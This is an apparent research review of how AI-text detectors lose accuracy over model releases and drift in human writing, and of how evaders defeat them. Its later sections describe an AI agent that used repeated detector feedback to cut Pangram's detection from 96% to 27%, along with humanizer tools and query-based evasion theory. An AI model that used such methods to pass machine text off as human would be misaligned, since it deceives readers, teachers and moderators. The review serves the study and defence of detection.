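Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 arXiv abstracts from 2010 and tested Pangram 3.2 on the results. Pangram labelled 34% of the rewrites as fully or partly machine-written and the other 66% as fully human. It made no mistakes on the original human abstracts and was nearly perfect on older models. With 100 abstracts, the true detection rate for GPT-5.4 could have been anywhere from about 25% to 44%, but sampling error can't explain the gap between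 that and near-perfect detection of older models. When they repeated the test after version 3.3.2 came out in May, detection of GPT-5.4 had improved greatly.

Pangram's own test at the time had a very different result. Masrour (2026) posted the results in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* the day after the release, and Ren and colleagues report that the detection rate was 99.5%. They do not know why the two results differ, but suggest that Pangram may have tested longer texts, or that their own prompt and abstracts were unlike Pangram's training data. Neither explanation is enough alone, since Pangram handled older models' rewrites of the same abstracts well. Perhaps Pangram could recognize GPT-5.4 in ordinary prose and familiar models in rewritten abstracts, but had trouble when both the model and the task were difficult.

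Pangram later acknowledged that version 3.2 had fallen behind on the latest models. It announced that version 3.3 brought a threefold improvement for GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement for Claude Opus 4.7. If these figures refer to the detection rate, version 3.2 caught at most a third of GPT-5.5 Pro's texts and less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's. If they refer to the reduction in missed texts, version 3.2 could already have caught most texts from both models.

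Emi (2025), in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?*, reported on GPT-5's release day that Pangram could reliably detect the model without having trained on it. Emi is one of Pangram's founders, and Pangram's low miss rate on GPT-5 in Nakajima and Mizuno's test is only weak support for the claim, because the company had had about nine months to add GPT-5 to its training data before it released the version they tested. Still, the two kinds of detector seem to have failed at different releases. Nakajima and Mizuno's own classifiers failed badly on GPT-5 but stayed above 85% on GPT-5.4, while Pangram apparently handled GPT-5 well and missed most of GPT-5.4's abstracts. Whether a release breaks a detector depends on what the detector has already learned as well as on the new model.

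### Tests that found little or no decay

Several careful tests have found hardly any errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier on 1,992 passages from six everyday genres, such as news, résumés and restaurant reviews. The machine passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On medium and long passages, Pangram had false positive and false negative rates of essentially zero for all four models. It was the only one of the four detectors that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing many more machine passages.

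This is good evidence that a detector can work across companies and everyday genres at one moment. It cannot show decay, because Jabarian and Imas tested in August 2025 on models that were already available and did not retest after later releases. They also set their main thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is, although Pangram did about as well at thresholds they fixed in other ways.

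The kind of text also seems to matter a lot. Both this test and Nakajima and Mizuno's included GPT-4.1. Their test ran a later version of Pangram on rewritten scientific abstracts, and it did worse on GPT-4.1 than the earlier version did in this test. It missed at least 6.5% of every model's rewrites.

In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of English and Russian texts from 38 models and tested whether new models are harder to detect. In one experiment, they removed a whole model family (Mistral, DeepSeek or Llama) from the training data, then tested the detector on a member of that family. The detector's F1 on machine text never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points, and its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate changed by about one point or less.

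These results are compatible with Nakajima and Mizuno's, despite the apparent contradiction, because removing a model family from the training set is different from moving forward in time. The detector still trained on other companies' models from the same period, and Nakajima and Mizuno found that detection often transfers well between such models. One of the three test models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, and other Qwen models stayed in the training set. A detector in real use has to classify text from the next generation of models before it has trained on any of them.

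In a second experiment, Tolstykh and colleagues tested two detectors on finding the machine-written passages in texts of mixed authorship. One did better on newer models, with F1 rising by about 0.11 per year of release date. The other improved less, and its improvement could have been due to chance. They warn against attributing these gains to newness, because the oldest models were also the smallest and the detectors had trained on few texts from them. Their collection doesn't allow a comparison of models that are similar in both size and the amount of text they contributed to the detectors' training.

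*SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for mathematical papers that works from the visible page, including its typeset formulas. For each of four models (o4-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5), its developers trained a detector on fourteen other models and tested it on the held-out one. Detection stayed good on the held-out models at a strict 0.1% false positive rate. A version that read the LaTeX source appeared to generalize less well, possibly because it had learned each model's markup habits, such as which symbols it puts around a formula. The training models included contemporaries of each held-out model and, for o4-mini, models released later.

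Training on models from the same period does not always help, though. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on rewrites from all 22 versions that preceded Muse-Glimmer, including several from 2026, it still missed more than half of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A test that holds out a few models at random can easily leave out the one release in ten or twenty that evades the detector.

### Other tests that follow versions in order

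*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families. Some versions were successive releases by one company, and others were modifications of an open-weight model. The table shows the AUROC of two detectors on five of the release sequences, averaged over five kinds of text. RADAR is a classifier trained adversarially against a paraphraser.

| Model family | Versions, in order | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
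|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023, Nov 2023, Jan 2024, Apr 2024 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.79, 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | May, Aug, Nov 2024 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.73 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet | Feb, June, Oct 2024 | 0.85, 0.86, 0.76 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku | Mar, Oct 2024 | 0.91, 0.65 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.73, 0.73 |

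Yu and colleagues conclude that all 14 detectors struggle as models change, but the size of the loss varies by detector and model family. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC hardly changed over four versions of GPT-4 and rose slightly on Qwen. On Claude Sonnet, it held steady at one update and fell by 0.10 at the next. Its largest drop came between two versions of Claude Haiku, where RADAR's AUROC fell by only 0.02. On academic writing and social media posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the newer Haiku fell below 0.5, which means it tended to rate the machine texts as more human than the human ones.

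These figures cannot show what would happen at a 1% false positive rate. Each kind of text included only 150 human examples, so a 1% threshold would depend on one or two of them. David (2026) warns in the Waterloo thesis *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* that many published detection rates at low false positive rates come from samples too small to be reliable. David also found that some detectors with a high AUROC caught almost no machine text at a low false positive rate.

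Nakajima and Mizuno's study left out Anthropic's models because of the company's terms. David's thesis partly fills this gap with classifiers trained on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The classifiers were good at detecting the models they were trained on, but they transferred unevenly between generations. A detector trained on one generation could work on another even when the reverse was not true. Vocabulary distance cannot explain this asymmetry, because the JSD between two models is the same in both directions.

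Yu and colleagues also found that adding a model family's first version to the training data helps a detector with later versions. For one classifier, this raised the AUROC on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 0.81 to 0.86, but by only about 0.01 on the updates to GPT-4o. Nakajima and Mizuno's results with frozen detectors show that training on an early version can work as long as the company's later models resemble it, but fails once a model like GPT-5 arrives.

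### Steps at some releases

The evidence fits sudden drops much better than steady decline. Most releases in Nakajima and Mizuno's sequence lowered a detector's detection rate by only a few percentage points, but two eliminated most of it. If every model supplied the same number of texts, those two releases would account for roughly half or more of the texts missed by detectors trained on past versions. The losses in EvoBench were also uneven, although they were smaller and were recorded with a measure that often doesn't reveal failures at strict thresholds.

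The frequency of such collapses is hard to estimate. Two in 20 releases is a rate of 10%, but if releases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The 20 releases also come from only three companies, and all the texts are abstracts from one journal. A detector's age is a poor predictor of collapse, as the frozen GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 detectors show. The size of a version number change is also a poor predictor, since Pangram 3.2 missed most of the abstracts from GPT-5.4, which sounds like a minor update.

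A new model can gradually lower a detector's overall detection rate even if the detector's accuracy on each model never changes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of texts from older models and 27% of those from a new one, and users gradually switch until the new model writes 60% of machine text. The overall detection rate will fall month by month from 95% to about 54%. An operator who doesn't separate results by generator could easily mistake this for gradual ageing and might not connect it to the release.

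## What happens when human writing changes?

Detector makers can update the machine-written half of their training data within days of a new model's release, because they only need to ask the model for rewrites. The human-written half is much harder to update. The pool of human writing that Emi and Spero described stops at 2021, and each year the people whose essays and abstracts are checked write a little less like the people in such a pool.

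Changes in human writing lead to false accusations, whereas a new generator mainly causes misses. False accusations become more likely when the machine half of the training data is newer than the human half. A model trained on 2026 text uses 2026 phrases in its rewrites, but none of the human training text contains them, so the detector can learn that recent wording is a sign of machine writing. This is one reason to take both halves from the same period.

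### Moving the cut-off back to 2010

To count false positives, testers need texts that people certainly wrote, and such texts are scarce for the years since 2022. Ren and colleagues got around this by pretending that language models had spread in 2010. They could then use writing from 2010 to 2020, which they knew people had written, as a stand-in for today's writing.

Researchers trained small classifiers on 2,500 human abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, and 2,500 machine abstracts from four models, then tested them on single sentences from every second year up to 2020. The false positive rate, the share of human sentences classified as machine-written, rose from 14.1% for 2010 to 26.6% for 2020. This increase was gradual, at a little over one percentage point a year, unlike the sudden failures on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Scores on machine sentences hardly changed.

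The false positive rates are high even for 2010 because single sentences give a classifier little information and the 0.5 threshold was not strict. By a rough calculation, if human scores follow a bell curve that slides towards the machine side without changing shape, the shift that raised the rate from 14.1% to 26.6% would raise a 1% rate at a stricter threshold to about 3%. The detector would then flag about 300 of every 10,000 human-written essays instead of 100.

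Ren and colleagues also tested a widely used method from Liang and colleagues, which uses word frequencies to estimate what share of a text collection is machine-written. With human text from 2010 as its reference, the method estimated that 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 were machine-written. The true share was close to zero in both years. Many studies of how far language models have spread rely on this method, so some of the growth they report could be ordinary change in human writing.

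Next, the team trained detectors on 2020 text and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. These detectors estimated a rise in model use more than three times that estimated by a detector that adapts to unlabelled recent text. Nobody knows the true figure. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the lower one, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that a large, professionally trained detector can handle the drift so far. But the same version missed about a third of the rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, so its low estimate may partly reflect missed machine text.

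The simulation is an imperfect guide to the years since 2022. A commercial detector trained on millions of texts in many genres should lose accuracy more slowly than a classifier trained on 2,500 abstracts. Computer science also grew a lot on arXiv during the 2010s, so some of the drift probably came from new subjects rather than new style. But scientists in the 2010s were not reading chatbot prose every day. If reading it pulls human writing towards machine writing, the real drift could be faster than the simulated drift.

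### The shortage of verified human text

Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with prominent detection companies and know of no solution except paying people to write. For now, researchers make do with substitutes.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compares abstracts from 2013–15 with abstracts from 2023–25. Any flag on an original from the earlier period counts as a false positive. Pangram and GPTZero flagged between 9% and 15% of the recent originals, but these flags could be errors or correct detections of undisclosed AI use. The results for abstracts that a model had lightly edited are also ambiguous. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% of the older and 49% of the recent. Recent human writing may have become more like machine writing, or some of the recent originals may already have contained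 machine text.

Another substitute is to borrow labels from a different detector, as Desai and colleagues did for 1,000 news articles published in November 2026. Pangram 4.1 classified 188 of them as machine-written, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same result as Pangram on 97.6% of the articles. The two detectors behave alike, but if both misclassify the same new human habit as machine writing, comparing their results will not reveal the error.

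Desai and colleagues also tested two models on stories, including 50 human ones that 20 venues had published in October 2026. The models did about as well on these stories as on the older fiction. That is mildly reassuring, although 50 stories are too few to reveal a small increase in false positives. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false positive rate of around 6%.

Researchers can pay writers for current text on current subjects, which is affordable for testing. At an assumed $10 a text, 1,000 texts would cost $10,000, enough to tell a false positive rate of 1% from one of 3%. Replacing a training pool of 28 million documents at that price would cost $280 million. A detector maker wouldn't need to replace the whole pool, but it would still need text in every genre its customers submit.

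The buyer also has to make sure that the writers didn't use a model, and a warning may not be enough. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers with access to a chatbot relied on it about equally whether or not they knew their text would be scanned for AI. The average overlap between their text and the chatbot's was 0.953 with the warning and 0.978 without it. Those writers were allowed to use the chatbot, so people under contract not to use one might rely on it less.

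Recording how a text was typed helps, but a detector must then tell a person's typing from an AI agent's. *Humanly* (2026) studied a writing tool that logs the writer's activity. It collected logs from people recruited online and from an AI agent using the same workspace, then tested whether three language models could tell them apart. GPT-5.1 caught 15% of the agent's submissions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60%, both without flagging any people. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 90% but wrongly flagged 5.9% of the people. Even a perfect typing detector would pass a person who retyped a chatbot's draft by hand.

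Even honest paid writing differs from the writing that detectors have to judge, because someone who writes a practice abstract for a fee has different habits from a scientist reporting a year's work. Ren and colleagues expect the shortage to be hardest on researchers who build small detectors, because companies may be able to afford the writers.

### Are people starting to write like language models?

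Words that language models favour have become more common in published writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete half-sentences from news articles of 2020–21 and compared its wording with the real endings to list the 20 words the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, use of these words in the news rose by 15.1% on average, while use of a comparison set fell by 4.5%. The listed words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages.

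In scientific writing, the change affects a limited set of words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) started from 14,484 common words and found that slightly over a thousand had shifted, including plain ones such as "good" and "happen", which became rarer. The paper calls this negligible compared with the tens of millions of distinct words in its collection. For detectors, the share of common words that shifted, about 7%, is more relevant because common words turn up in most texts.

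This evidence doesn't show whether people are imitating chatbots or using them without saying so. A journalist may write "emphasize" after seeing it in chatbot answers, or a chatbot may have written the sentence. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, call this "human-authorship indeterminacy" and avoid it by studying unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a model's words. They compared 22 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words that models overuse, 14 became more common and 6 less common. The overall rise was moderate and statistically significant, while synonyms of those words showed no clear trend. Because the rise in speech was much smaller than the spikes in scientific writing, Anderson and colleagues suggest that most of the written increase comes from people using the tools. They leave open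 whether models caused the spoken increase, since many of these words were already becoming more common.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study and gives stronger evidence about the cause. The team analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release, and used the combination to predict how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above the prediction 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and the typical peak was about 50% above the prediction. When the team repeated the analysis with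 false release dates in earlier years, the effect disappeared.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. So people pick up a model's words without meaning to, although the experiment tested this over minutes rather than months.

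An increase of this size should weaken a detector's evidence but not eliminate it. Suppose a word appears in 20 of every 1,000 machine texts and 1 of every 1,000 human texts. Seeing it then multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 20. If human use rises by 50%, that factor falls to about 13. The combined effect of many such words could be larger, and neither speech study tested detectors, so the effect on false positives is still a guess.

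People can also stop imitating chatbots' word choices. By early 2026, after "delve" became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, its use in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the predicted level. OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it too. A frozen detector that still treats "delve" as a sign of machine text is relying on a word that newer models use less than people do.

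### Who gets the false accusations

In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, presented at the social media research conference ICWSM, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) tested academic detectors on social media posts from 2019. A language model was very unlikely to have written posts that old, so nearly every flag can be counted as a false positive without verifying who wrote the post. The audit covered YouTube comments on news videos and Reddit comments of more than 50 tokens. The table gives the share of 2019 comments that four detectors flagged in three Reddit communities.

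| Detector | r/Democrat | r/Republicans | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 72.9% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | 21.4% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 12.5% |

RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and counts the changes. Ghostbuster combines word probabilities from several weak language models. Dutta and colleagues had set both detectors to a 1% false positive rate on their original test data, but both flagged between 9% and 18% of these comments. The shift from test data to Reddit raised false positives far more than a decade of drift in scientific abstracts probably would.

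Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion and may disadvantage Black and LGBTQ+ communities. The political pattern is weak. Ghostbuster flagged r/Republicans more than r/Democrat, and on YouTube two of the three detectors in the main comparison flagged comments on CNN videos less often than comments on Fox News videos. The results for r/BlackPeopleTwitter are also mixed, since two detectors flagged it most and two flagged it least.

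The pattern is more consistent for comments about LGBTQ+ people. On all three news channels, RAIDAR, RADAR and Ghostbuster flagged these comments more often than comments overall. For example, Ghostbuster flagged 28% of them on CNN's videos, compared with 17% of all comments there. The audit recorded where people posted and what they wrote about, but not who they were, and it did not include commercial detectors.

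Older posts cannot show how detectors treat current human writing, so the team also tested comments from 2024. Some flagging rates rose and others fell. On r/Republicans, RAIDAR's rate doubled to 22.2%, while Binoculars' dropped to 10.0%. Either change could come from new human writing habits or from machine-written comments.

### Why harmless apps cause less trouble

Malware detectors have had less trouble with changes in their harmless class. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier on Android apps from 2014 and followed its scores through 2015 and 2016. The average score of harmless apps stayed almost constant, while that of malware drifted towards the harmless side and crossed the threshold after ten months. This happened partly because malware increasingly contained features that the classifier associated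 with harmless apps, such as commonly used web addresses.

Harmless apps change too, but *DRMD* (2025) attributes this to developers adding new features, which does not make the apps more like malware. Human writers, by contrast, have begun to pick up the vocabulary of machine text. Text detectors may also have less room for error, because mirror texts give them little besides wording to use, whereas malware and harmless apps do different things.

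Malware researchers can also keep their harmless examples up to date by using antivirus scans to label new apps. No similar test works on a finished essay, because a person and a machine can write exactly the same words.

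## What happens when people try to avoid detection?

Evaders, unlike ordinary writers, change their texts in response to the detector. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued in *Adversarial Classification* that classifiers built to follow concept drift can't solve this problem, because they allow for data that changes over time but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

### Filtering as a game

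Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but every change to the message has a cost, because a message that strays too far from the sales pitch stops selling. Let W(x, x′) be the cost of turning message x into x′, and let G be the gain from getting the message through. The spammer looks for the cheapest x′ that the filter passes, and sends it only if

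W(x, x′) < G

Otherwise the spammer leaves the message alone and the filter catches it.

The team tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word. The spammer knew exactly how the filter worked and could change up to 20 words per message. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages the filter missed. Each column uses a different ratio for how much worse it was to block a legitimate message than to let spam through.

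| Filter | 10 times worse | 100 times worse | 1,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unchanged spam | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Ordinary filter, after the spammer's move | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Filter that anticipates the move | 93 | 123 | 164 |

One move by the spammer defeated the ordinary filter completely. The third row shows a filter designed to counter this kind of evasion. For each incoming message, it calculates the probability that the spammer started from a different spam message and disguised it as this one. It caught as much spam as the ordinary filter did before the evasion and flagged no legitimate mail.

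This recovery generously assumes that the filter's designers know the spammer's costs and strategy. It was also incomplete when every change had to roughly preserve the message's meaning. In that scenario, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages after the spammer adapted and the anticipating filter missed 164, still well above the original 94.

Ordinary drift did much less harm. Dalvi and colleagues trained the filters on the mailing list and tested them on a different collection of email, where they performed only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection.

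When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other over repeated rounds, the game never settled. Words that helped spam get through in one round became evidence of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. Once those words were rare in spam, the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, and the spammer used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but the filter that anticipated the spammer's changes beat the ordinary one in every round.

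### What an evader can learn from yes-or-no answers

Real spammers rarely know exactly how a filter works. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an evader who learns about the filter only by submitting messages and seeing whether it flags them. The evader starts with one message that the filter flags, one that it lets through, and an ideal message that would sell best, then tries to find a message that gets through and is as close as possible to the ideal.

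"Adversarial Learning" (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proves results for linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features can take any value, an evader can get a message past the classifier with changes as close as desired to the smallest that would work. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally, the evader can find a disguise that takes at most twice the minimum number of changes, so at most ten if the best disguise takes five.

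In both cases the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, so it stays manageable for large classifiers. This is surprising in the present-or-absent case, because no known efficient method can always determine whether a particular feature matters at all (the problem is NP-complete), but the evader can succeed without fully understanding the classifier.

Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes only two possible messages. An evader who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an enormous number of messages. But such a filter would block nearly all legitimate mail.

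Modern text detectors are neural networks, so these proofs do not cover them. The proofs also assume that the evader can give a message any combination of features, which is harder to do with prose. Even so, they suggest that keeping a detector's weights secret offers little protection if anyone can submit texts to it. A conference can hide its screening results from authors, but authors can still check their drafts on a commercial detector's public site.

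### Who is deterred and who pays

Later theorists call this kind of problem strategic classification, and economists call the player who moves first, here the classifier's owner, a Stackelberg leader. A leader who knows the other side's costs can plan for its response, as with the anticipating spam filter, but cannot plan for an unexpected one. Ren and colleagues, who apply this theory to text detectors, note that its models usually include a cost for manipulation, since otherwise evaders could change their submissions without limit.

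Suppose a detector flags every text that scores above 2. A machine text scores 5, and each edit lowers the score by 1.5 and costs the evader 1 unit. After one edit the text scores 3.5 and the detector still flags it. After two it scores 2 and passes. If the detector's makers lower the threshold to 0.5, the evader needs a third edit. Whether the evader makes it depends on how much passing is worth.

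| Value of passing | Threshold 2 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | Gives up | Gives up |
| 2.5 units | Makes two edits and passes | Gives up |
| 10 units | Makes two edits and passes | Makes three edits and passes |

The stricter threshold deters only people who value passing at between 2 and 3 units. People who value it more make one more edit. If the value people place on passing is spread evenly from 0 to 10 units, the share who give up rises from 20% to 30%.

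Lowering a detector's threshold to catch edited machine text also flags more human writing. Suppose the scores of human texts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 flags about 23 of every 1,000 human texts, and a threshold of 0.5 flags about 309. Honest writers may also start editing their work to avoid being flagged. If each edit lowers a score by 1 point, someone whose own essay scores 2.3 needs one edit to pass at the first threshold and two at the second.

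The makers could instead try to make each edit less effective. If an edit lowered the score by only 0.75, the evader would need four edits to get from 5 to 2, and the threshold could stay where it was. Training on evasive text is supposed to do this. But humanizers reduce the effort each edit takes. At 0.1 units of effort per edit, four edits take only 0.4 units, so almost anyone who wants to pass will make them. The main remaining deterrent is any damage the edits do to the text.

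### Three rounds against text detectors

Ren and colleagues ran the game for three rounds, using scientific abstracts from 2020. The evader was an AI agent that could submit rewritten abstracts, see the detector's predictions and try again, without needing the detector's weights.

The agent's first target was Pangram, which caught 96.0% of abstracts that a model had rewritten without trying to evade detection. After the agent had tried 10 candidate approaches, Pangram caught 27.0%. It wrongly flagged essentially no human abstracts in either test. Ren and colleagues checked that the rewrites generally preserved the original content.

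They couldn't retrain Pangram, so they continued with a small detector of their own. They retrained it each round on all the machine text from earlier rounds, including the evasive text, and then let the agent attack the new version. In the third round it caught 49.2% of the machine-written sentences and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones. Comparing this 49.2% with Pangram's 27% doesn't show how much retraining would help Pangram, because the detectors differ and Pangram judged whole abstracts rather than single sentences.

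The agent stopped once the detector, on average, rated its rewrites at least as likely to be human-written as machine-written. If it had continued, detection might have fallen below 49.2%.

Retraining made evasion harder. The agent needed 10 candidates to beat Pangram, 15 to beat the detector in the second round and 35 in the third. Having to make 35 attempts would seriously deter a person editing by hand, but an automated agent can make them easily. The detector also had an advantage in this game, because the team gave it correctly labelled examples of the evader's earlier texts, whereas a company that runs a public detector doesn't know which of the texts it receives are evasive.

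Most of the experiment used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Detectors trained only on that model's ordinary rewrites did badly when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the evasive abstracts, and the loss in performance from the unfamiliar generator added to the loss from evasion.

The evasive text could still be distinguished from human writing, though. Ren and colleagues used test-time adaptation, which adjusts a detector to the unlabelled texts it is judging. The adapted detector caught 99% of the machine sentences in the last round while flagging about 10% of the human ones. It could do this because it was able to shift the decision boundary that the agent had learned to evade.

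### Training on known humanizers

Evasion first became a prominent problem for text detectors in 2023, when Krishna and colleagues at Google Research showed that a paraphrasing model could get machine text past the detectors of the time while keeping most of the meaning. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero credit that result with setting off a wave of commercial humanizers. The result is now mainly of historical interest because detectors have improved a great deal. The *DAMAGE* detector caught 91.6% of paraphrased academic texts from RAID at a 5% false positive rate, before it was trained on any humanized text.

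Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and added output from the best ones to a detector's training data. They humanized both human-written and machine-written texts and kept the original labels, so the detector would learn to ignore the changes humanizers make. This material was only 0.68% of the training set, though they showed it to the detector repeatedly. They tested five detectors on student essays.

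| Detector | Humanized text caught, default threshold | Human text flagged, default threshold | Humanized text caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 34.5% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| RADAR | 79.3% | 51.9% | 5.1% |
| Binoculars | 29.7% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| Their detector, no humanized training text | 73.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| Their detector, with humanized training text | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

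At the default threshold, the training raised detection of humanized text from 73.1% to 97.5%, but it also raised false positives from 0.27% to 3.40%. At the same 5% false positive rate, detection rose by only 2.5 percentage points. That gain is still worthwhile because it more than halved the misses, but much of the improvement at the default threshold came from flagging more texts of every kind. In the terms of the worked example, the training made edits less effective, but it also acted like a lower threshold.

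When the team trained on all the humanizers, including the poor ones, the false positive rate reached 6.0%. Pangram has since said on its website that it has not released several internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, because they wrongly flag more human writing.

Humanizing also often makes text worse. Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o compare texts before and after humanizing and choose the more fluent version. It chose the humanized one 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. Some of the worst tools inserted invented citations or strings of question marks. Such flaws may deter a student who needs a good grade more than someone filling a website with cheap articles.

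Paraphrasing can also defeat watermarks. In the same study, a test for Google's SynthID watermark caught 66.5% of watermarked passages at a 1% false positive rate. After a paraphraser rewrote them, it caught 1.5%, barely above the false positive rate. The passages were only 200 tokens long, and watermarks are harder to detect in short text.

Jabarian and Imas independently tested one commercial humanizer by running every machine passage in their collection through it once, at its default setting, and measuring the share each detector missed. Pangram missed between 0% and 5%, depending on the genre and the generator. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. Pangram missed none of the novel excerpts, and its worst results came on short product reviews. Here too, the rewriting could damage the text. One humanized passage about respectful language cited a 2017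 recommendation by "The Council of Mayo Clinic" that was not in the text before rewriting.

Jabarian and Imas expect these results to change, and describe a continuing arms race between detectors, language models and humanizers. Their test is also easier than it looks. Masrour and colleagues had listed the same humanizer among the high-quality tools they used for training, so Pangram had probably seen its output before.

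### Why a fresh opponent is a harder test

A test on known humanizers measures how often a detector catches text rewritten by a few fixed tools, and the detector's makers can train on the output of each one. A new opponent looks at the finished detector and searches for a way of rewriting text that lowers the detection rate as far as possible without taking more effort or money than passing is worth. The detector's average rate on known tools is a poor guide to how low that search can push it.

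Suppose each method of rewriting text has a 5% chance of getting most texts past a particular detector. A test that uses one randomly chosen method will usually make the detector look robust. But an opponent who tries 10 methods has a 40% chance of finding one that works, and an opponent who tries 35 has an 83% chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a real opponent learns from each failure and should do better.

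The published results fit this distinction fairly well. The table compares them by what the evader could learn about the detector. The first row is Epoch AI's style-imitation test, in which the models got no feedback from any detector.

| Test | Evader's access to the detector | Attempts | Machine text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an author (Epoch AI) | None | One | 82–90%, three commercial detectors |
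| Commercial humanizer (Jabarian and Imas) | None | One | 95–100%, Pangram |
| Humanizer tuned to the detector (Masrour and colleagues) | Its verdicts on one set of texts | One round of tuning | 93.2%, their own detector |
| AI agent (Ren and colleagues) | Its predictions after every attempt | 10 candidates | 27.0%, Pangram |
| AI agent, third round (Ren and colleagues) | Its predictions after every attempt | 35 candidates | 49.2%, their own small detector |

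The third row is the strongest evidence for the defenders. Masrour and colleagues collected humanized essays that their detector had missed and trained a new humanizer to imitate them. The detector still caught 93.2% of the new humanizer's output at its default threshold, and all of it at a 5% false positive rate. They attribute this to patterns from the underlying language model that remain whatever the humanizer does. But they trained the humanizer for only one round, so it could not learn from its remaining failures. Its output was also less fluent than the best commercial tools' output, winning only 14% of the comparisons.

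Besides access, the rows differ in the version of Pangram and the kind of text tested, and essays may be easier for a detector than rewritten abstracts. So the gap between 93.2% and 27.0% can't all be due to the number of attempts. The experiment by Ren and colleagues is better evidence that repeated feedback helps evasion, because the agent beat each new version of the detector, even after it had been trained on the agent's earlier tricks.

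Malware research shows that protection against one attacker may not extend to another. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a Windows malware detector designed to keep up with drift. An attacker who could only query the detector got about 13% of malware past it, while one who had full access to its weights and could change its input features directly got all of it past. Training the detector against the first attacker cut that attacker's success rate to about 5% but left the detector fully open to the second. Training it against the second gave no protection from the first.

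In a study of three years of Android malware, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026, *REPLICANT*) found that updating a detector to keep up with drift and hardening it against evasion brought largely separate gains. A method that combined the two achieved both gains.

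## How should a detector be tested over time?

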